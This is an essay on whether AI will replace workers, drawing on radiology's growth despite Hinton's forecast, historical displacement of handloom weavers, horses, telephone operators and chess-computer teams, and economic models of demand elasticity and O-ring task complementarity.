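The forecast was wrong about jobs. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and that average pay is $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, which suggests that Mousa's figure is for 2024. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470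 of them open for more than sixty days.

These figures are for physicians who interpret scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton made no forecast about them.

Hinton was closer to the truth about the task itself. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and commercial models have since beaten radiologists in benchmark tests for many other conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models. But many radiologists still don't use them. By one 2024 estimate, 48 per cent used AI at least occasionally, and Issue Number One, a publication at the City University of New York's journalism school, reported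 in 2026 that about 30 per cent had used it routinely in 2025.

### Why good test results changed so little

Most of these models perform one task on one kind of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest scans. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 per cent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans.

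The models also tend to be less accurate outside the hospital that supplied their training data, because staff elsewhere may use different scanners or record their findings differently. Mousa reports drops in accuracy of up to 20 percentage points. Developers often fail to check for this. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Newer models that cover many conditions at once may reduce these problems, so the problems may matter less in the next decade than they did in the past one.

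People can perform worse with a tool than without it, even when the tool is accurate. The FDA approved an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without the software identified 68 per cent. Many in the first group seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

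Radiologists also do more than read images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders for scans. A tool that halved reading time would have saved them 18 per cent of the working day. But caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, so if the other work grew in step, hospitals would still have needed about 2.5 per cent more radiologists (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025).

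That result depends heavily on the 36 per cent figure. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and spend almost all their time reading scans. The same tool would cut the number of these radiologists needed by more than a third, even with the larger caseload. The study is fourteen years old and covers only hospital staff, so it probably understates how exposed the profession is today.

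Doctors may also order more scans when scans become cheaper or faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch to digital systems, and that imaging use per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. The productivity and usage figures are only loosely comparable, because the hospital is Canadian and other improvements also made scans faster in the same years.

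AI may have had a similar effect since 2016, but radiologists would probably have become busier without it, because much of the growth in demand has other causes. Older people need at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, more Americans have health insurance, and emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Are radiologists a special case?

Radiologists have legal protections that most workers lack. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA holds software that works alone to a much higher standard than software that assists a doctor, and requires new approval when a developer retrains a model. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed, and one sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The reader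 who questioned the 36 per cent argued that these rules explain the outcome better than rising demand does, and that workers without them, such as software developers, should expect a different outcome.

As long as the law requires a physician to read scans, better software cannot replace all radiologists, so their continued employment is weak evidence of what would happen in an occupation without that protection.

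Herpfer replies that when the reading of medical images is automated, doctors spend more time on their other tasks. This would hold even without licensing requirements, but only while people still do those tasks better than machines and hospitals want more of that work.

A stronger reply, I think most readers would agree, starts from what the rules leave open.

The rules require a physician to read each scan, but they don't limit how many scans one physician may read with a machine's help, and developers of assistive tools only have to match products already on the market. Hospitals could legally have met demand with fewer radiologists if those tools had saved a lot of time. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, says the company's software saves close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports. But Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice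 in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that checking AI output adds work. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, only 46 per cent of radiologists said that the accuracy of AI met their expectations. The law already allows these tools, so their modest uptake suggests that their quality also limited their use.

The legal barriers can also be overcome. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is approved to work without a physician. It can be used only for adults not already diagnosed with the condition, and it must reject blurred pictures and refer those patients to a specialist. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, compensates clinics for harm from its errors if they have followed the instructions. Other developers could make the same offer once their models are reliable enough for them to afford it, and radiologists'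 jobs would then depend much more on their work other than reading images.

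## When did machines that were expected to help workers replace them?

The official projections for telemarketers and programmers missed the size of declines that had already begun. It is harder to foresee the decline of an occupation that is still growing, especially when a new machine is causing the growth. Handloom weavers, working horses and telephone operators each grew in number because of one machine, then lost their work to another that could do the tasks the first had left to them. People who partnered with computers to play chess went through something similar within about a decade.

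Such a reversal is a forecasting error only if someone predicted that the machines would keep helping people. Clear predictions of this kind are rare, and the best-documented one is about chess.

### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. British inventors mechanised spinning first. From the 1780s the new mills turned out so much cheap yarn that manufacturers needed many more weavers, who worked by hand in their own cottages. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives these estimates for Britain:

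| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned, on average, about 35 per cent more than building labourers. Their pay collapsed in the 1820s, although their number had fallen by only 5 per cent by 1832. Most of the job losses came later, and by the middle of the century building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers. Anyone who followed only the number of weavers would have noticed the change about ten years late.

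According to Allen, the weavers' high pay helped cause their replacement. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. Averaged over the working day, it passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The slower machine could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A separate machine also prepared the yarn, so one woman with an assistant could run two looms.

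Allen calculates how fast a power loom had to run to break even. When weavers' pay was high, a standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence, so a loom needed only 33 passes of the shuttle a minute. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the piece would have sold for 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes. Engineers did not reach that speed until around 1820, after many years of improving looms that were already in use.

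Allen concludes that without the high pay the power loom might never have been invented. Judging by Allen's own comparison with Ulster, I think its invention would more likely have been delayed.

Linen weavers in Ireland still worked by hand in the 1840s because their wages were low. Manufacturers adopted power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the workforce and raised wages. Allen thinks they would eventually have switched even without the Famine, as looms improved.

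The closest thing to a documented forecast comes from a dinner in 1784, when Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, suggested mechanising weaving. The mill owners there replied that the process was too complex and skilled, according to EBSCO's *Patenting of the Steam-Powered Loom*. They were eventually proved wrong, but they gave no date, and Cartwright spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable loom. A weaver who trusted their judgement would have done well for the next thirty years. Allen quotes nobody who predicted that weavers' high pay would last, so the case is mainly evidence of a reversal.

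At least one observer expected power looms to replace handlooms faster than they did. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an 1840 report by an investigator named Hickson, who was surprised at how many cotton handlooms were still in use despite the "gigantic competition of the power-loom".

The growth in factory weaving that Bessen describes had not made up for these losses in Britain by 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand artisans. By Allen's figures, the 250,000 power looms of 1850 needed about 125,000 weavers at two looms each, roughly half the number who had worked handlooms in 1820.

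### Working horses and Leontief's comparison

Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and horses did most of that work. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) puts the peak number of working horses in England at 3.25 million, in 1901, some seventy years after the first railway between two large cities. Motor vehicles then took over the short journeys too, and by 1924 the number of horses had fallen below 2 million. On American farms, tractors replaced most of the horses and mules, whose numbers fell from roughly 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

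For many years, Wassily Leontief used the horse as a warning about human labour. tim h, an economist writing on LessWrong, traces the comparison to 1966. Leontief (1983), *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, forecast that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had in farming. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his reasoning from 1982. He argued that earlier machines had replaced human muscle and left mental work to people, but computers were starting to do that too, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide.

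Rising output per worker is poor evidence that a machine is making workers more valuable. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, points out that horses seemed to become more productive as tractors replaced them. If a farm's harvest stays at 100 tonnes while its horses fall from ten to two, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 50, although the tractors are doing the extra work.

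Unlike horses, people can change occupation and own capital, which is the usual reply to the comparison. A horse that no longer pulled a cart had few other jobs and received no share of what tractors earned. But changing occupation helps people only while there are other tasks that employers would rather give to them, and owning capital helps only those who have enough of it. Clark notes that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their work, but it no longer covered their feed. People could likewise, in principle, remain employable at a wage too low to live on.

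Leontief replied instead that human beings can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support family incomes without holding back the technology. He quotes nobody who had expected horses to keep their work, so their decline, too, is a reversal rather than a failed forecast.

### Telephone operators

In early telephone exchanges, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The need for operators grew faster than the network. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. Calls in large cities had to pass through more operators, each of whom had to learn more of the system.

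Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, counted operators in the American census:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 |

AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919, which let callers make local connections themselves through mechanical switches. By 1930, 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the national number of operators was still rising. By 1940, 60 per cent had dials, and the number of operators across all industries was only about 5 per cent lower than in 1930. National figures did not show most of the replacement because the network was growing and other businesses were hiring operators for their own switchboards.

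To measure the effect of the machines, Feigenbaum and Gross used the fact that cities switched to dial at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, for example, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. They studied about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. In simplified form, they estimated

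Y = β × Dial + city effect + year effect + controls

Y is an outcome such as the percentage of a city's young women in work, and Dial is 1 after the switch and 0 before it. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The controls allow for different trends in cities of different sizes. β is the effect of the switch, provided that cities that switched would otherwise have developed like similar cities that did not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups in the decades before the switch.

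The analysis of later cohorts covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T recruited most of its operators. After a switch, the number of them working as operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. But the share of the group in work hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, report that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in worse-paid ones.

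The margin of error on the employment result runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, and the lost operator jobs were equivalent to only 0.66 per cent of young women in the group. The employment figures alone therefore do not quite rule out the possibility that every lost job left one more woman out of work. But the growth of other occupations in the same cities makes this unlikely. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers.

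Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names at marriage. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years on, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators still. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among all those still in work, the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation was about 10 points higher. (These pay comparisons use each occupation's typical earnings in 1940, so they miss any change in pay within an occupation.)

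In this case, the shift to other occupations came largely from young women who had never been operators. Older operators, who had put the most time into the job, suffered much of the harm.

### Why it took ninety years to replace the operators

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978. For the first three decades the main obstacle was quality. AT&T tested automatic equipment from the early 1900s and found it no cheaper or better than its operators until about 1917.

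*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows that the operators also did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. AT&T had to find other ways to do this work, and it also had to rewire exchanges, print new directories and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters on the dial to let them spell out the start of the name.

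After that, cost was the main reason for the delay. Mechanical switching saved the most money in large cities, where manual operation was most complicated, and it was not worth the expense in small towns until the equipment improved or the towns grew.

AT&T had built its network on the assumption that operators would connect the calls, but that was a design choice rather than a forecast. The company's explicit forecast, made by its engineers in 1917, was good. They estimated that machines would reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent where they were installed. Outsiders made larger errors. At congressional hearings in 1940, some people warned of complete mechanisation "in a few years", but it took another 38 years. Many people also feared that young women's opportunities had gone for good, but other jobs were replacing the lost ones.

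The operators who remained after a city switched to automatic exchanges handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience. Machines later took over much of this work too. Leontief wrote in 1979 that a million long-distance calls had required several thousand operators thirty years earlier, several hundred a decade later, and only a few dozen by the time he was writing.

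### Chess players with computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and tournaments for teams of people and machines followed. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov, writing in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010, attributed their success to skill in directing the machines, and concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone.

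Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee drew a general lesson from this in *Race Against the Machine* (2011). They wrote that the best chess player was a team of humans using computers, rather than a human or a computer alone, and they saw the same pattern throughout the economy. They advised people to compete using machines rather than against them. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of someone expecting machines to keep complementing human work, although they gave no date and were writing mainly about work in general.

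In chess, the advantage of pairing people with programs has since shrunk and may have disappeared. The amateurs of 2005 could improve on the programs' play because programs then had weaknesses, particularly in long-term planning, and a person could compare several programs and decide which lines to examine further. Later programs became much better at these judgements. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself without studying human games, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, without losing any of their 100 games.

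The best remaining evidence on human-computer teams comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This leaves people little room to improve on the machine, but it doesn't prove that they add nothing, since two perfect players might also draw every game. Tournaments that match teams against the same programs running alone on equal hardware would test this directly, but they have become rare.

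### How the remaining tasks became targets

New technology first increased demand for weavers and telephone operators, which gave inventors and employers more to gain by mechanising their work. Cheap yarn made weavers scarce and expensive, and the growing telephone network made manual switching a bottleneck. One AT&T official warned in 1930 that if the company kept growing at its current rate, it would soon need most of the eligible young women in American cities.

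Replacement did not require high pay. Chess programs overtook their human partners because programmers were trying to make them better at chess, not to save the partners' wages. In all four cases, the decisive change was that a later machine became good enough at the task the earlier one had left to people. The later decline in bank tellers was different, because remote banking mostly removed customers' reasons to visit a branch.

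Employment was still growing and pay was still high shortly before machines replaced these workers, so neither could have been used to predict the change. Early machines for the task workers still did would have been a better sign, but not of when the change would happen. Cartwright's first loom came almost twenty years before a profitable one, and Strowger's switch came thirty years before AT&T adopted the technology.

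## When does cheaper output create more work than the machine removes?

Factory weaving gained jobs because, as cloth got cheaper, sales rose by more than enough to make up for the labour that power looms saved. The size of such a rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. James Bessen, the economist who studied factory weavers and bank tellers, used ε to model why an industry can add jobs for a century as it automates and then lose them.

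### From productivity to jobs

Bessen, in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, starts with an industry in which each worker makes A units, so L workers make A × L. Competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost of a unit, p = w/A, where w is the wage. Customers buy D(p) units at that price. Since output must equal sales,

L = D(p)/A

Suppose productivity A rises by one per cent and the wage stays the same. The price falls by one per cent, so customers buy ε per cent more, but each unit takes one per cent less labour. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 per cent, and it rises only if ε is above 1.

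Doubling productivity halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, stays constant, sales change by a factor of 2^ε and employment by a factor of 2^(ε − 1). With ε = 1.5, sales reach 2.83 times their old level and employment rises by 41 per cent. With ε = 0.5, sales reach only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls by 29 per cent.

### Why demand stops responding

In practice ε varies. Bessen draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. When stone gets cheaper, people who already buy it pay less, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. In the early nineteenth century the average American adult had one set of clothes, so cheaper cloth met a large demand. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and when prices fell further they mainly bought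 more curtains and upholstery.

A simple example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Suppose a product has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. People buy one unit for each use that is worth more than the price. The wage is 80, and productivity doubles three times:

| Output per worker | Price | Units sold | Workers | ε at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
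| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 10 | 90 | 11 | 0.11 |

The first doubling adds ten jobs, the second removes them, and the third removes nearly half of the rest. Bessen proves that ε is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones for several common distributions of values, including the normal and lognormal. Employment in such markets will rise and then fall if the price starts high enough and keeps falling.

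### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

Bessen tested the model on American consumption of cotton cloth, steel and motor vehicles, assuming that values follow a lognormal distribution. Consumption per person is then

D = γ[1 − Φ(x)], with x = (ln(p/w) − μ)/τ

Here γ is the most that people would ever consume, μ determines the middle of the range of values, τ measures their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bessen mostly used labour productivity instead of w/p because its records go back further and fluctuate less. The last column of the table follows from Bessen's estimates of τ.

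| Good | ε at the start | ε at the end | Share of maximum consumption at which ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 24% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 52% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 70% |

The curves account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per person, but this close fit is less impressive than it sounds because productivity and consumption both rose for most of the period and the curve has three adjustable numbers. The better evidence is that a constant ε fits badly enough for Bessen to reject it for all three goods.

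Employment can be predicted by multiplying consumption per person by population and allowing for imports, productivity and working hours. The prediction follows the actual rise and fall in employment fairly closely, except for events such as the Great Depression. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the labour needed to make it more than tripled. The number of production workers later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 in the broadwoven textile industry, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Employment in the car industry peaked nearly a century after it did in textiles.

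Jobs can peak long after ε falls to 1. Bessen's estimates imply that ε for cotton fell to 1 around the middle of the nineteenth century, when Americans were consuming about 32 yards each a year, but the industry kept adding workers for decades because the population was growing. A forecaster who knew ε exactly but ignored population growth would have predicted the decline in jobs far too early.

Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment in those industries was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling. Bessen concludes that the pace of automation determines how fast employment changes, while the price elasticity of demand (ε) determines whether it rises or falls. This counts against the view that only "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but raise productivity little, reduce employment, at least within a single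 industry.

### When the rule fails

The cotton estimates stop in 1995 and the steel estimates in 1982 because of trade. After those dates, Americans bought much of their cloth and steel as imported clothes and machinery, which Bessen's consumption figures omit. Employment fell well below the model's predictions, so the model does not explain the final job losses. However, Bessen cites research attributing most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

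Rising incomes could also have increased demand without any fall in prices. Bessen argues that lower prices mattered more, because American output per person rose 30-fold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. His model cannot separate the two causes well, because it uses the price relative to the wage, so doubling the wage has the same effect as halving the price. He tried letting income have an additional effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. The difference matters a great deal for some services, such as health care. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that richer households tend to want more health care but not necessarily more cars or fridges. Employment in health care could therefore grow even if patients hardly respond to prices.

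The model also assumes that competition passes savings on to buyers. This holds fairly well for cloth and steel, where the ratio of wages to prices moved closely with productivity (correlations of 0.98 and 0.88). But a firm that faced no competition and kept its price the same would need only half its workers after productivity doubled, however high ε was. Lower prices may also have little effect where an insurer pays the bill, as for many medical scans, or where nobody buys the output by the unit, as in much scientific research.

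An industry's employment can grow while one of its occupations shrinks. Suppose an occupation accounts for a fifth of an industry's costs, and software halves the work it does per unit of output. The price falls by 10 per cent, and with a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 1.5, sales rise by 17 per cent. The industry then needs 17 per cent more of its other workers but 41 per cent fewer people in the automated occupation. If wages are its only cost and everyone earns the same, its total employment rises by about 5 per cent. The automated occupation would avoid shrinking only if ε were at least about 6.6. For most occupations, then, an industry ε slightly above 1 is far too low to prevent job losses.

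Industry totals can also hide workers outside the factories, as they did with the British handloom weavers. This is a smaller problem for Bessen's American figures, since home production of cotton cloth in 1820 equaled, by his estimate, the work of only 5,600 full-time workers.

More demand creates jobs only if people are still needed to meet it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition for an occupation to grow, which is that the technology must be a poor substitute for the worker. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) argues that complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. Others, such as telegraph operators, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Bessen expected automation by AI to remain mostly partial for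 another 10 or 20 years, but he was judging the AI of 2018, which failed at many tasks that people do.

Where AI can fill whole positions, an ε above 1 may not protect workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates such a labour market. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with ε = 1.5 but by 0.7 with ε = 4, although AI does about a third of the work in both cases. When firms can expand a lot, they put AI into new positions instead of replacing existing staff. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are better evidence that the threshold can be well above 1 than of its exact value.

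### Can a forecaster know ε in advance?

Bessen estimated the curves from the whole record, including the decades after demand had levelled off. A forecaster has only the first part of the curve and has to guess the rest. Even the full record leaves a lot of uncertainty. When Bessen used cotton prices instead of productivity, the estimated point where ε falls to 1 moved from about 32 yards per person to about 10.

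Bessen suggests that demand is likely to be elastic where a technology addresses "large unmet needs", which is a sensible starting point but not enough to go on, as the cotton estimates show. By the time the elasticity of demand (ε) had fallen to 1, Americans were consuming only a quarter of the cloth they would eventually want. For cars, ε didn't fall to 1 until consumption had reached 70 per cent of its eventual level. The difference comes from how widely possible uses vary in value, which is hard to observe before the price has fallen.

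Recent attempts to measure demand for AI have produced very different estimates. Anthropic (2025) studied the tasks for which customers' software used its Claude models. In the raw data, tasks that cost 1 per cent more were about 3 per cent more common, probably because people use AI most for work that is both valuable and expensive to run. After Anthropic adjusted for task characteristics, a 1 per cent higher cost was associated with 0.29 per cent less use, a result it calls preliminary.

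The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the price of AI fell by 43 per cent while use rose 11.1-fold. If the lower price were the only cause, ε would be about 4. But models also improved and more companies learned to use them, so use would have grown even at a constant price. Anthropic's comparison between tasks avoids some of this problem, but it cannot show what customers would start doing if all AI became much cheaper.

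Neither figure is the ε needed to forecast employment, because a law firm could use ten times as much AI without its clients wanting any more legal advice.

Bessen suggests looking at how demand responded to earlier software in the same industry, because the elasticity of demand, ε, usually changes slowly. This should work for a decade or two if AI makes existing services cheaper, but not if it creates new ones. Bessen notes that past forecasters consistently failed to anticipate major new uses of technology.

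The only test of the model outside the three industries is in Bessen's *Automation and Jobs*, which predicts that computers should do more for employment outside manufacturing, where fewer markets are saturated. Its estimates for American industries between 1984 and 2007 mostly agree. Computer use was associated with hours worked growing about 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly in manufacturing and 1.3 points faster elsewhere, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. Other calculations also favour the industries outside manufacturing, but in one of them computers reduced work in both groups, and in another they increased it in both. The model may therefore be better at ranking industries than at predicting whether a particular one will gain or lose jobs.

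OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, published in April 2026, attempts such a ranking for the whole American labour market. It scores more than 900 occupations on how much of the work AI could do, whether the work still needs a person, and how strongly demand would respond to a lower price. According to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, the occupations most at risk include data entry, bookkeeping and editing, while software engineering, graphic design and the creative arts could grow. The framework gives forecasters a rare list of guesses about ε made before most of the price changes have taken effect.

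## What happens to the tasks left to people when the others are automated?

When a machine takes over half of a job's tasks, workers have more time for the rest, which can make their work more valuable. Assuming that only half a job is left overlooks this. Whether workers earn more also depends on how many other people could do the remaining tasks, and on how soon machines can do them too.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

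In many kinds of work, one bad step spoils the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production therefore multiplies the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. He named it after the seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product takes ten steps and a worker does each at 90 per cent of the best possible quality, the product is worth only 35 per cent of a perfect one. At 95 per cent for each step, it is worth 60 per cent.

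Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job. In the simple version that aleximas sets out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of a task is a times the hours the worker spends on it, or θ (theta) if a machine does it. With h hours and n tasks, of which machines do k, output is

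Y = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has four hours, and quality equals the hours spent (a = 1). Without machines, the worker spends one hour on each task, and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 1, the worker can spend two hours on each of the others, and output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

The worker in this job still works four hours and produces four times as much. The job would score 50 per cent on an exposure index, and many readers would take that to mean that machines had replaced half of the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which simply add up the exposed tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

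The machine doesn't even have to match the worker's original quality. In the example, output rises as long as θ is above 0.5, because the extra time for the other two tasks makes up for the machine's poorer work. The table shows output for two levels of machine quality:

| Tasks done by machines | Hours for each remaining task | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
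| 1 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 16 |

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a forecaster cannot judge tasks one at a time. In the example, when θ = 1, the first machine adds 1.4 units of output, the second adds 1.6, and the third adds nothing.

Firms may also automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve gradually. Suppose renting a machine costs 1.45 units of output. One machine would leave the firm with 2.37 − 1.45 = 0.92, which is less than the 1 it had before. Two machines would leave it with 4 − 2.9 = 1.1. The firm therefore uses no machines until their quality reaches about 0.99, and then automates two tasks together.

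Labour income can rise under partial automation. A bottleneck task limits the output of the whole process until someone does it well enough, so good work on it raises the value of everything the machines do.

All this assumes that extra time makes the work better. That may well be true of a lawyer planning a client's strategy, but not of a clerk who has already filed a document correctly. If quality grows only with the square root of the hours, automating two of the four tasks raises output to 2 instead of 4. If extra time makes no difference, output stays at 1 and the worker has two hours to spare. The firm then needs only half as much labour for the same output, and the 50 per cent reading of the index is right.

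Even where extra time for the remaining tasks helps, the number of jobs depends on demand. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, a fourfold rise in output per worker removes half the jobs if firms pass all their savings on to customers.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans is similarly cautious about a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in May 2026. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". But lawyers, for example, might instead have less legal work to do. Once each case takes a tenth of the labour, they all stay employed only if clients bring ten times as many cases or the lawyers spend longer on the remaining part of each case.

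There is some evidence that the remaining tasks become more valuable. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements and found that firms that adopted information technology asked for more diverse skills and paid more at every skill level, though these firms may differ from others in ways that also raise pay. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, cite a study of firms by Hampole and others, which found that higher average exposure to AI reduced demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it because workers moved their effort to their other tasks. This is close to what Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts.

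However, the tasks in a job aren't always complements. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), the effect of automating one task depends on how much one party knows that the other does not. When this gap is small, automating one task makes the others cheaper and reduces the surplus workers generate, but when it is large, automation can have the opposite effect.

### What happens when the last task goes

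In the four-task example, suppose that machines do three of the tasks and keep improving, while the worker spends all four hours on the last one, at quality 4. The firm could also give that task to a machine. The table compares the two choices:

| Machine quality (θ) | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
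| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

If the price of the output stays the same and machines cost little, the last column is the most the firm would pay the worker. This maximum rises ninefold as the machines improve from 1 to 3, then falls to zero by the time they reach 4. Gans argues more generally that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to the worker improves.

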